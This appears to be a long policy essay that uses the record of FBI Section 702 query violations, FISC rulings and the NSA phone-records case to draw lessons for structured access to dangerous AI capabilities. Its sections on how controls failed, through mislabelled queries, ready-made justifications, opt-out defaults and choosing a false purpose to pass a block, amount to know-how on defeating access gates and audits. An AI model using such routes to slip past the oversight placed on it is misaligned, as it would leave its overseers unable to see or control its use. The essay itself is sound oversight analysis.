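# What the record of warrant-gated surveillance queries teaches about structured access to dangerous AI capabilities

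## What is being compared, and why?

Structured access means letting people use an AI capability only through a controlled service, whose operator decides who may use it, for what, and under what monitoring. AI companies have adopted it for models that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. American intelligence agencies have much longer experience with a comparable arrangement, in which their staff may search a store of private communications only under rules on purpose, approval and record-keeping. One of those agencies, the FBI, broke the rules on a large scale for several years. Auditors, judges and members of Congress documented in detail what went wrong and what the bureau changed, and their records are evidence of how such controls work when ordinary staff have to follow them.

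### How the surveillance works

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets the US government compel American communications companies to hand over the emails, calls and other messages of foreigners abroad. Elsewhere in FISA, the government must persuade a judge, for each target, that there is probable cause to think the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 has no such requirement. In 2025 the government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 and 606 under the probable-cause provisions, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders and the rules attached to them stay in force until the orders expire, according to the Congressional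 Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which consists of eleven federal judges and does most of its work in secret, reviews the rules for surveillance. Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence tell the court what kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or weapons proliferation, and submit written procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what comes in. The judges check the procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and look at how the agencies have carried them out in practice. They can limit or end the programme, and they sometimes refuse a request. In February 2025 the court turned down a new certification on drug trafficking because two agencies' procedures did not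 spell out a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved the certification in April, after the government had rewritten the procedures.

The judges learn about day-to-day conduct largely from the National Security Division (NSD), a part of the Department of Justice (DOJ) whose lawyers audit FBI searches. The court's rules require the government to disclose every violation it discovers.

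No agency may use Section 702 to target an American, or anyone inside the United States. But when a foreign target writes to an American, the whole exchange goes into the database. The agencies call this incidental collection. In its public explainer, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the intelligence community concedes that it has been "unable to devise an accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate" of how much it collects this way, at least without further intruding on people's privacy.

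Four agencies receive the raw messages: the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI. Raw messages are officially called "unminimized", meaning that no one has yet decided whether they contain foreign intelligence or whether the agency may keep them. The FBI may receive messages only from targets relevant to a full national security investigation that it already has open. In 2024 those were about 3.67 percent of all targets, or roughly 10,700 people and groups. The FBI's share still attracts most of the controversy. The FBI is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and Congress wrote a set of search restrictions for it alone.

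### What counts as a query

A query searches messages that an agency already holds, without collecting new ones. The government's explainer compares it to looking for an old email in an inbox by typing a word or phrase. If the search term is likely to identify a U.S. person, the search is a U.S. person query, and stricter rules apply. "U.S. person" covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and many associations. Whether a term identifies someone can depend on context. The FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) gives the example of "Ford Crown Victoria", which is not a U.S. person term unless it appears with a licence plate number.

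Critics call these "backdoor searches" because they let an agent read the messages of someone the government could not have put under surveillance without an individual court order. Officials answer that a query can bring up an American's messages only if a lawful foreign target sent, received or held them, and that many searches are meant to protect that American. Both descriptions are accurate, which is part of why the argument has lasted so long.

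The FBI used 7,413 U.S. person query terms in 2025. In 2022, it used 119,383, according to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*.

Every FBI query has to be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". This is the query standard, and the bureau's procedures break it into three tests:

- **Purpose.** The person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence. Curiosity about a neighbour fails, and so, with narrow exceptions, does a search meant only to turn up evidence of an ordinary crime.
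- **Justification.** The person must have a specific factual basis for expecting the search to find foreign intelligence. A hunch is not enough, and neither is a general wish to check a list of names for anything suspicious.
- **Design.** The search must be reasonably tailored to bring back foreign intelligence without unnecessarily bringing back other things. A common surname with no date range or case file attached would be hard to defend.

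The "reasonably likely" standard is fairly relaxed in practice. NSD's lawyers judged that more than 99 percent of the U.S. person queries in the year to April 2025 met it. Yet only 38 percent of queries returned any Section 702 information in 2024, and 28 percent in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). So the auditors cannot be reading "reasonably likely" as "more likely than not". An empty result doesn't prove that a search was bad, because the test concerns what the analyst knew beforehand. It can also be useful to learn that a possible victim's name is absent from a hacker's messages. Still, the 99 percent figure measures compliance with the standard as NSD reads it, and a stricter reading would produce a lower figure.

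### One lawful search, step by step

Suppose that in 2025 an analyst in an FBI field office learns that hackers working for a foreign government have drawn up a list of American hospitals to attack. The list includes the email address of one hospital's network administrator. The analyst wants to know whether the hackers have mentioned that address in messages the FBI already holds, so that the bureau can warn the hospital. Finding and warning victims is one of the main uses that officials cite for U.S. person queries.

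She can search only because she has passed a training course on the rules within the past year. She must first decide whether to label the search as a U.S. person query. The address belongs to someone in the United States, and the procedures tell her to presume that such a person is a U.S. person unless she has reason to think otherwise. (The presumption is reversed for someone who is abroad or whose whereabouts she does not know.) If she wrongly marks the search as foreign, it can go ahead without a lawyer's approval and falls outside the audit that covers every labelled U.S. person query. She also has to consider whether the term falls into a sensitive category. She would need the personal approval of the FBI's Deputy Director to search for an elected official, a political candidate or a journalist, but a hospital administrator is none of these.

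Next she needs a written reason for the search. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered, reports that in most cases where auditors found too few facts to support a search, the FBI had failed to connect the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. Our analyst therefore has to write down both that the address was on the hackers' list and that the hackers work for a foreign state.

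She sends an approval form to her field office's chief lawyer or that lawyer's deputy. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), the 2024 law that tightened the FBI's query rules, also allows a supervisor to approve the search, but the bureau chose to require a lawyer's approval. She can search without approval if she reasonably believes that the search could help avert a threat to someone's life.

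Once she has the approval, she opens the database. It leaves out Section 702 material by default, so she has to opt in. She marks the term as a U.S. person term, types in her statement of facts, and enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. The search then runs. If she had chosen "evidence of a crime" as her only purpose, the software would have blocked it.

The FBI must then keep a record of the search term, the date and the user for at least five years, and it must store the analyst's written reason and the approval where overseers can examine them. Each week, NSD's lawyers start auditing the previous week's U.S. person queries, and RISAA gave them 180 days to finish auditing each one. As enacted, the requirement to audit every query lasted only until April 2026. The lawyers count even a search for a mistyped address as a violation, reasoning that the analyst had no factual basis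 for searching the address she typed, and they report it to the FISC and to Congress.

The consequences for her depend on fault. The FBI can overlook a typing error. After a finding of negligence, she loses access to the data until she has retrained, and a third such finding within two years triggers a review of whether she should have access at all. Suspected deliberate misuse goes to the bureau's internal investigators.

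### Where the warrant comes in

No judge looks at the search at any point in this sequence. Most U.S. person queries have never needed a warrant, so "warrant-gated" describes what reformers have asked for better than what the FBI had to do. The gate was an internal standard that FBI staff applied, DOJ lawyers audited, and a court reviewed as a whole once a year.

The one narrow exception was that from 2018 to 2024 the FBI had to obtain a FISC order before opening the results of certain searches that sought only evidence of a crime. RISAA then replaced that rule with a near-total ban on such searches. A House amendment to create a general warrant requirement failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. The requirement had still not been enacted in November 2026, when privacy advocates were pressing for it as a condition of reviving the law (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic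 Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

When a search needs a judge's permission, an outsider decides beforehand whether it can go ahead. For most of the FBI's searches, insiders controlled access and outsiders reviewed the records afterward, which is much closer to what an AI company can build for itself.

### Structured access to AI

The idea of structured access comes from *Structured Access*, a book chapter by Toby Shevlane (2022). AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings they should release and which they should withhold. Shevlane thought the debate had overlooked the option of letting people use a trained model without giving them the file itself, which they could copy and inspect. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

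He argues against relying on selective publication because know-how does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous portions. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Published files also tend to spread, and their author cannot recall them. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that proves harmful.

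Shevlane defined structured access as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. He divided use controls into those built into the software, such as a model that never learned a dangerous skill, and procedural ones, such as vetting users and denying access to people with the wrong purpose. The FBI's record is relevant mostly to procedural controls, and we can learn little from it about how to stop someone from stealing a model.

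OpenAI's GPT-3 was his main early example. OpenAI approved users individually, sorted proposed uses into acceptable, forbidden and case-by-case, and monitored what people did. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "structured access" for access by outside testers, who need to examine a model's internals without taking a copy of it. Several companies now also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

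The set of controls between a user and sensitive data or capabilities, here called a gate, has the same six parts in an FBI database and an AI service, although the two have little in common as technology.

| Part of the gate | FBI U.S. person query after 2024 | AI service as Shevlane describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Staff with current yearly training | Approved users, possibly in tiers |
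| Stated reason | Written facts behind each search | Declared use or application |
| Approval | FBI lawyer, or the Deputy Director for some sensitive terms | Developer's decision on sensitive uses |
| Log | Term, date, user, reason and approval | Developer's monitoring of what users enter |
| Audit | NSD review of every labelled query | A possible outside body to monitor compliance |
| Sanction | Retraining, suspension, loss of access, discipline | Loss of access |

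The later parts depend on the earlier ones. Auditors can check only what the log contains, and they can judge a search only if someone recorded the reason for it. Only people whom auditors catch face sanctions. The audit is the least developed entry in the AI column, and in Shevlane's chapter it is still a proposal.

### Why look at the FBI

AI access programmes are young, and outsiders know little about how often they fail. The surveillance gate has been running since 2008, and its record includes declassified FISC opinions, annual statistics, and NSD's findings on thousands of individual searches. The Inspector General's staff also interviewed 26 officials. The FBI tightened the rules in stages, and there are violation counts from before and after, so one can at least try to work out what effect each change had.

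NSD and the FBI both belong to the Department of Justice, so the main auditor and the agency it audits answer to the same attorney general. The Inspector General relied on NSD's legal judgements rather than re-examining individual searches, and could cover only the first year after RISAA. The official figures are therefore better evidence of the direction of change than of the true number of violations.

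Shevlane anticipated the most obvious objection to structured access, that it leaves decisions to developers who have a commercial interest in selling access and who may answer to nobody. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards and oversee the developers. Section 702 had outside oversight from the beginning, by a court, the Justice Department and congressional committees, and the FBI still ran tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. The FBI had reasons to want those searches, since an agent who fails to look may miss an attack. An AI company that controls a dangerous model also has reasons to grant access, because it can lose a customer each time it refuses. In both cases, the question is whether restrictions on access work when the institution enforcing them wants to allow it.

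## How did the FBI come to run hundreds of thousands of improper searches?

For several years after 2008, NSD's lawyers found few serious problems when they audited the FBI's searches. The number of violations began to climb around 2016 and stayed high until the FBI changed its search software and tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022. The figure most often quoted from this period is 278,000 improper searches. Most of the people who ran them seem to have been agents and analysts doing ordinary work, under a rule that they and their auditors read differently, with software that made it very easy to search too much. There is little sign that many of them were snooping.

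Their managers also encouraged them to search often. Just Security's *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, a critical analysis of the court's rulings, reports that the FBI ran 3.1 million queries on one system alone in 2017, counting those on Americans and foreigners together. An FBI official told the judges that the bureau "encourages its personnel to make maximal use of queries" as long as they follow the procedures. Searches of Section 702 data had to meet a stricter standard than searches of the FBI's ordinary files, yet the FBI had built its systems to search both at once and urged staff to do so from the earliest stage of an investigation. The judges thought this conflict created "an environment in which unduly lax applications" of the standard were more likely.

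### Two readings of the same rule

Until 2024, a search met the standard if it was reasonably likely to retrieve either foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Many FBI staff thought this let them search for anyone in a group the bureau had some reason to care about. NSD's lawyers thought staff needed facts about the particular person.

Searches on murder victims show how far apart these readings were. The Anchorage Daily News reported in May 2023, from a newly unsealed FISC opinion, that between 2016 and 2020 FBI staff searched for people named in police homicide reports, including victims, relatives and witnesses. The Justice Department found that there was no reasonable basis to expect results. The FBI argued that a search on a homicide victim was reasonably likely to retrieve evidence of a crime simply because the person had been killed. That might be true of a search of the victim's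 own phone, but Section 702 data comes from foreign targets, and there is no particular reason to expect a murder victim to have been in touch with one.

Vetting also led to improper searches. In 2020 an analyst ran 656 searches, apparently on people the FBI was considering as informants, to see whether the database held anything damaging about them. Someone who vets a person this way often expects to find nothing, which is nearly the opposite of what the standard requires. The FISC had already criticized dozens of searches on potential informants in 2018, but the practice continued.

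In 2018 the court blamed many of the violations partly on the "lack of a common understanding within FBI and NSD" of what "reasonably likely" meant. NSD audited the FBI's searches, so the auditors had contributed to the problem. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the court said in September 2021 that the FBI and NSD still did not share an understanding of the standard, and it called the FBI's version "unreasonably lenient".

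The FBI did retrain its staff. *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, quotes a 2016 government assessment that described "additional, formalized retraining". It also notes that the FBI revised its procedures after violations in the second half of 2017. The brief presents the violations that the court reported in 2018 as the result of relying on such fixes. That timing fits the retraining but doesn't quite fit the revised procedures, because the largest case in the court's opinion dates from March 2017, before the revision. Retraining could hardly teach staff the rule while the bureau and its auditors disagreed about what it required.

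### One reason for thousands of names

Software made these misreadings far more damaging. One of the FBI's main search tools, the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), let users run batch queries, in which a long list of terms is searched in a single action under a single justification. The government counts every term on the list as a separate query, so one poor decision could produce thousands of violations.

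In March 2017, the FBI ran queries using 70,000 identifiers associated with people who had access to its buildings and computer systems, against the advice of its Office of General Counsel. On one day that December, it ran more than 6,800 queries using Americans' Social Security numbers.

The government defended searches like these by telling the court that a batch could meet the standard as a whole even if no single name on the list would meet it alone. If the FBI learned that an employee of a certain company was planning a crime, but not which one, this argument would justify searching for information on the entire staff. The judges allowed that such a search might be reasonable "in the abstract", but they doubted that the argument was consistent with the FBI's procedures, which required "each query" to meet the standard.

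Just Security objects that the theory sets no limit on how broad a search can be. A longer list is more likely to turn something up, so the argument for a search gets stronger as the search gets less selective. The NSA had used the same argument to justify collecting the phone records of nearly every American, until an appeals court ruled against it and Congress changed the law in 2015. The objection seems right. The company example is plausible only because the group is small and the FBI has a specific tip about someone in it, and the theory requires neither.

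In the second half of 2018, one person ran a batch of more than 100,000 improper queries. That batch accounted for about 97 percent of the Section 702 violations that auditors identified across all agencies between June and November of that year, according to ODNI's *Release of the 21st Joint Assessment of Section 702 Compliance* (2021). Another batch, of just under 2,000, brought the share to almost 99 percent. Together they pushed the official "compliance incident rate" up to 33.54 percent. The rate, which ODNI calls imperfect, divides violations of every kind by the average number of accounts and other facilities under surveillance, not by the number of searches, so it doesn't mean that a third of searches were improper.

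Three later cases caused the most political trouble when the government unsealed the court's April 2022 opinion:

- **Protesters.** In June 2020 the FBI ran a batch query on 133 people whom police had arrested during the unrest that followed the killing of George Floyd. Officials said they were looking for counterterrorism information, and maintained afterwards that it had been reasonable to expect foreign intelligence. Redactions in the opinion hide why they thought so.
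- **The Capitol riot.** After 6 January 2021 an analyst ran 23,132 queries on presumed Americans to look for foreign influence. The analyst had no indication of foreign influence connected with the terms. Fox News reports that the analyst needed only three batches to run them all.
- **Campaign donors.** An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department auditors found that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough ties to foreign influence activities to satisfy the standard. The candidate lost the election.

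The donor case is the clearest example of how batch searches went wrong. The analyst gave a foreign intelligence reason, and a search limited to those eight identifiers would have been lawful. But the reason applied to the campaign, and donating to a candidate is almost no evidence that a person has dealings with a foreign government.

A very large batch could still be proper. The government's transparency report for 2021 describes batches containing about 1.9 million terms related to potential victims of foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. The Justice Department reviewed the batches and found them compliant, according to a passage quoted in *Is the FBI Conducting Unlawful Searches on Americans?* by the American Center for Law and Justice (ACLJ), a conservative legal group. The ACLJ is suspicious of a government that clears one of its own agencies, but it is sensible to distinguish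 these searches from those on the donors, because the hackers' potential victims already had a link to a foreign power and most of the donors did not.

### What the court found in 2018

In its annual review in October 2018, the FISC accepted the FBI's search standard as written but held that the FBI's practice broke the law in two ways.

The FBI's procedures violated Section 702 itself, which requires procedures that limit how agencies keep and spread private information about Americans. With so many unjustified searches, the FBI's procedures were not doing that. They also violated the Fourth Amendment, under which the court weighs the government's need for a search against the intrusion on privacy. The judges called the government's interest in foreign intelligence "particularly intense", but still ruled against the government because there were "demonstrated risks of serious error and abuse"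 and the procedures did too little to guard against them.

Weak audits made matters worse. Some field offices went two years or more without a visit from NSD, whose lawyers checked only a small portion of searches when they came. The FBI also didn't record the reason for each search, although the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center all required a written reason for searches on Americans. An auditor could see that someone at the FBI had searched for a name, but often couldn't tell why. The judges thought it "entirely possible" that other large violations had escaped notice.

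The public did not see the 2018 ruling for almost a year. The government appealed it to a higher court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, and lost. The FBI then accepted a remedy proposed by the FISC's own appointed outside lawyers. Before reading the contents of messages found by a search on an American, staff would have to write down why they had expected the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

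Just Security predicted that this remedy would not be enough. Agents who misunderstood the standard would write down their misunderstanding, and NSD had too few people to read much of what they wrote. The remedy also did not address batch queries. The 2020 and 2021 cases largely support the prediction.

### Ready-made reasons

The FBI weakened the remedy further when it built the software. From 2019 the system prompted users to label each term as a U.S. person term, a presumed one, or neither. If they chose either of the first two, it hid any Section 702 content until they gave a reason. They could type one or pick one from a drop-down list of common situations, such as "subject of an investigation" or "in contact with a surveillance target".

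The procedures required a statement of facts about the particular search, but a menu entry describes only a type of search. If an analyst chose the entry for a target's contact, the record did not show which target or how the analyst knew about the contact, so an auditor had nothing to check. The judges had hoped that writing out a reason would make people consider whether they had one, but picking an entry takes a second and little thought. In September 2021 the court said it was "questionable how effectively" the menu produced the required written statement of facts. The FBI removed the ready-made options that autumn.

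Users also entered their reason for a search after it had run, and according to Just Security, they had to give one only if the search returned Section 702 data and someone wanted to read the contents. An analyst could therefore run thousands of names, get no hits, and never have to give a reason.

Users could run a query without giving a reason if they mislabelled it. NSD found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries in 2021, many of them from large batches. In over 90 percent of these queries, the user had not marked an American's identifier as a U.S. person term. The government couldn't count these searches properly, and the system had not applied the extra protections to them.

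### Searching without meaning to

Some people who broke the rules did not know they were searching Section 702 data. DIVS searched many databases at once, and it included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. An agent who wanted to look someone up in the FBI's ordinary files could easily run a surveillance query by accident. NSD attributed a significant number of violations to this default.

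The FBI deliberately included the data by default. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that this was meant to make staff less likely to miss information that could help prevent an attack. The choice is understandable, because if an agent misses a warning in the FBI's own files, people may die and there will be an inquiry, whereas the subject of an unnecessary search will almost certainly never find out about it.

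But the default setting was incompatible with the standard's purpose test, because people can't have a purpose for a search they don't know they are running. Training could remind them to opt out, but anyone who forgot broke the rule. The setting also encouraged habits that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, criticised in 2023. In a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the board wrote that the FBI had treated the databases "essentially as a search engine for routine use". The FBI reversed the default in the summer of 2021.

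### The problem persists

The court grew more critical as more cases came in. In November 2020 it said the FBI's failure to apply the standard seemed "more pervasive than was previously believed". In September 2021 it called the problems "substantial and persistent", and said the FBI's reforms so far had been "constructive" but insufficient. It ordered the Justice Department to describe what it was doing to make the FBI apply the standard properly.

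The court's April 2022 opinion described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", a phrase highlighted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's notice *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023). Judge Rudolph Contreras wrote that violations had been "persistent and widespread". He warned that if the latest changes didn't fix them, the court might have to substantially reduce the number of FBI staff with access to the raw data.

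This time, however, the court held that the FBI's procedures, as implemented, satisfied both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, according to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*. Most of the conduct Contreras criticised came before the mid-2021 changes, and he said he was encouraged by the amended procedures.

### What the figure of 278,000 counts

The total became public with the April 2022 opinion, and news organisations gave different dates for the searches. The Anchorage Daily News wrote that the opinion detailed violations "logged between 2020 and early 2021". Fox News dated all 278,000 to the year ending November 2021 and described them as searches on U.S. citizens.

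The earlier dates fit the cases better. Both outlets include the protest searches in the total, and the FBI ran those in June 2020, before Fox's year began. Fox may have taken its dates from the government's transparency report, which counted FBI queries from December 2020 to November 2021. Even the earlier dates start too late for some of the searches on homicide victims, which go back to 2016. The dates probably show when the government "logged" the violations, which for some searches was years after staff ran them.

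The number is a count of queries that broke the rules, with each search term counted separately. It is a poor guide to how many people were affected, since one person can have a name, a phone number and several email addresses. It is an even worse guide to how many bad decisions FBI staff made. One or two analysts ran the donor batch and the three Capitol riot batches, which together come to more than 42,000 queries, about 15 percent of the total. The total excludes the 2018 batch of more than 100,000 queries, which was run before the period counted.

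The real number of improper searches was probably higher than 278,000, because auditors had examined only a sample of searches and the pandemic limited even that. According to ExecutiveGov, reported violations fell between June 2020 and May 2021, and the official assessments for that year noted that the pandemic could have skewed the numbers. ODNI (2025) attributes swings in the FBI's violation rate partly to the effect of COVID-19 on NSD's reviews and partly to large batches of searches. Since a single decision could produce a whole batch, the number of improper decisions was probably far lower than the number of improper searches.

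An internal audit gives a better idea of how common the problem was. In a statement carried by HSToday, a homeland security news site, the FBI said that 96 percent of its searches complied with the rules after the reforms, a "14% improvement" on an audit from before them. The earlier rate was 82 or 84 percent, depending on whether this means 14 percentage points or a 14 percent increase, so roughly one search in six was improper before the reforms. The FBI was auditing itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

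### Carelessness, misunderstanding and misuse

Officials mostly blamed confusion, and much of the evidence supports them. The arguments over homicide victims and informants were real disagreements about what the standard meant. The accidental searches of Section 702 data, and probably most of the wrong labels, look like carelessness that the software made likely.

Deliberate misuse was rare among the cases that auditors found. President Biden's intelligence advisory board found no evidence that anyone had wilfully misused the FBI for political purposes, and noted that the Justice Department had identified only three incidents of intentional misconduct among millions of queries, according to Fox News. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, however, wrote of "several examples" in which overseers had found "improper intent" to get around the rules. The FISC had also seen a few staff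 members search for personal reasons before 2018, but was less worried about these searches because they would be hard to prevent completely.

These numbers are minimums. Until late 2021, many records gave no reason for the search, or only one picked from a menu, so auditors often had to rely on what people told them afterwards. Someone who had looked up a neighbour could say they had misunderstood the rules, which was plausible because many of their colleagues had.

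The targets included people arrested at racial justice protests, Capitol riot suspects and members of Congress, so they do not suggest that the FBI favoured one party. But many of them came to the FBI's attention because they had taken part in politics, which is bad even if the bureau treats left and right alike.

The 70,000 queries of March 2017 are harder to classify. The FBI ran them against its own lawyers' advice, so it knew of the objection, but it may have sincerely believed the lawyers were wrong. The judges left both possibilities open when they wrote of queries that showed a misunderstanding of the standard "or indifference to it". Indifference would also help explain why an analyst would run 19,000 names when only eight justified a search, since narrowing the list would have taken work and the software accepted all of it.

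The government's best mitigating point is that some of the largest batches exposed nobody's messages. None of the 100,000 queries in the 2018 batch returned any Section 702 data, and the court noted that nobody accessed raw Section 702 information as a result of the 23,132 Capitol riot queries. That matters a great deal to the people on those lists. It also suggests that the 2018 search had little basis, since 100,000 terms reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence should have returned some data. But in December 2017, an FBI official improperly reviewed raw data from 1,600 queries on Americans. The public still doesn't know what, if anything, the FBI did with the information it found on the protesters and the campaign donors.

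## Did requiring a court order work better?

A 2018 rule required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain crime-only searches. The rule looked much stricter than the FBI's internal standards and was in force during the years of mass improper searches, but by late 2021 the bureau had never asked for such an order. Judges also controlled access to the NSA's database of phone records and to ordinary FISA wiretaps. Both arrangements had serious failures, and in both the judges relied on government information that turned out to be wrong.

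### The order the FBI never sought

The 2018 rule covered a search only if it used a U.S. person term, was not designed to find foreign intelligence, and was part of a "predicated" criminal investigation (a formal one, opened on specific facts) unrelated to national security. Agents could skip the order if they reasonably believed the messages could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. Courts had allowed the government to gather foreign intelligence without ordinary warrants, and the FISC's appeals court thought Congress was responding to a concern that this constitutional exception might not cover everyday criminal cases.

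The rule required an order only to read the contents of messages, so agents could still run the search without one. It also left out searches made before a predicated investigation, and the FBI runs many of these, as the court pointed out in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020), a post on a national security blog. The judges therefore kept a separate reporting requirement, first imposed in 2015, for crime-only searches at every stage.

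The rule did very little, even within its narrow scope. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order in Response to Querying Violations* (2021) reports that by September 2021 the government had never applied for an order, although it had reported a number of violations. For March to May of that year, the FBI reported more than 1,055,000 queries on U.S. persons and another 976,000 on presumed U.S. persons. The FBI said none of these queries was only about crime. Its records had marked 14 as crime-only, but it reviewed those and decided that none qualified.

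The court said this reporting "strains credulity". It conceded that a law enforcement agency could in theory run two million searches in three months without once looking only for evidence of an ordinary crime, but thought under-reporting "far more plausible".

The judges first suspected the software, which treated every search as a search for foreign intelligence unless the user changed the setting. An agent who changed it might have to go to court before reading the results. Leaving the default in place let an agent read them without an order and without having to lie.

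They also blamed the FBI's broad view of which searches might turn up foreign intelligence. In August 2019 the bureau searched Section 702 data for about 16,000 people. NSD thought the searches were justified for seven of them, while the FBI maintained that all the searches were proper. People who read the standard that generously will seldom conclude that a search is only about crime. In May 2021, the last month of the quarter with no reported crime-only searches, the FBI was still defending its earlier searches on homicide victims as likely to retrieve evidence of a crime.

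The lack of applications is less damning than the lack of reported searches. The FBI needed an order only when a search had returned messages and someone wanted to read them. The government had told the court in 2015 that crime-only searches "rarely, if ever" returned anything, but the violations show that the FBI did sometimes need an order. More than three years after Congress passed the rule, the court was still ordering the government to explain what the rule's key phrases meant.

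The ban that replaced the court-order requirement in 2024 has exceptions for threats to life or serious injury and for the government's duties in litigation. Even when a lawyer approves an exception, the software blocks the agent from running the search, and technical support staff run it and pass on the results. NSD officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the ban had effectively eliminated improper crime-only searches, which had been a common violation.

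A ban is easier to follow because an agent no longer has to work out whether an investigation is predicated or relates to national security. But the software still relies on users to state their own purpose, so an agent can get past the block by selecting foreign intelligence. Much of what NSD credits to the ban is probably due to the other controls on searches for Americans, such as lawyers' approval. The ban also covers only Section 702 data. When the software blocks a search, it displays instructions for running the same search on the FBI's other FISA data, where no lawyer has to approve it.

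### The NSA's phone records

In May 2006 the FISC began ordering daily bulk deliveries of call records to the NSA. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people not under investigation, and the court later wrote that this would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse. It agreed because the government said the records were vital for finding terrorists and proposed strict limits on searching them. Analysts could search only with a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular foreign groups.

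The judges set this test, but the NSA decided which numbers met it. In January 2009 the court learned that the agency had ignored the test every day since the programme began. The NSA kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list with each day's new records. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list that month, the NSA had approved only 1,935 (about 11 percent) as meeting the test, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009).

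The NSA did require approval before analysts could investigate a match further in the phone records. It explained that some of its staff had thought the court's limits applied only to "archived" data, not to newly arrived records. Since the NSA decided when to archive the records, this interpretation would have let it choose when the limits applied. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the interpretation "strains credulity", a phrase the court used again about the FBI twelve years later.

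The government had also described the list wrongly to the court. In August 2006 it reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that all had passed the required checks. The NSA lawyer who drafted this description had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The government repeated much the same account in every later report up to December 2008. The NSA said afterwards that the people involved had meant different things by the same words, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

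For more than two years, the judges kept renewing the programme on the basis of a false description. Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on 9 January 2009, according to the department's memorandum to the court (Department of Justice, 2009). The judges found out when the department notified them six days later.

Some of the other violations resemble the FBI's accidental searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 newly authorised analysts, who had already been trained, searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the test. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training, and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved numbers. Two others then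 searched with 280 unapproved numbers, apparently with the new software fully in place.

In March 2009 Walton concluded that the government had broken the limits so often that this part of the programme "has never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each search. Each request had to name the phone number and give the facts behind the suspicion. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. the next business day.

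This rule did require a court order for each case, but it did not last long. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, NSA analysts had regained authority to search by 30 October, when Walton renewed the programme again and allowed them to share results with trained colleagues.

Walton could shut the analysts out of the database, a power that no Justice Department auditor had shown over the FBI. He was less able to judge whether the programme should exist. The NSA pointed to 275 reports it had sent to the FBI, and to three preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened as a result. He was not very impressed, because the FBI can open a preliminary investigation without finding a terrorist. But the government kept telling him that the collection was vital to national security, and he thought it would be imprudent to stop it. He had to rely on the government's assurances about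 the programme's value just after learning that its statements about compliance had been wrong.

### A separate order for each target

Ordinary FISA surveillance comes closest to what most people mean by a warrant. The FBI writes an application about a particular person, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause. The judge normally hears only from the government, so a good decision depends on an accurate application.

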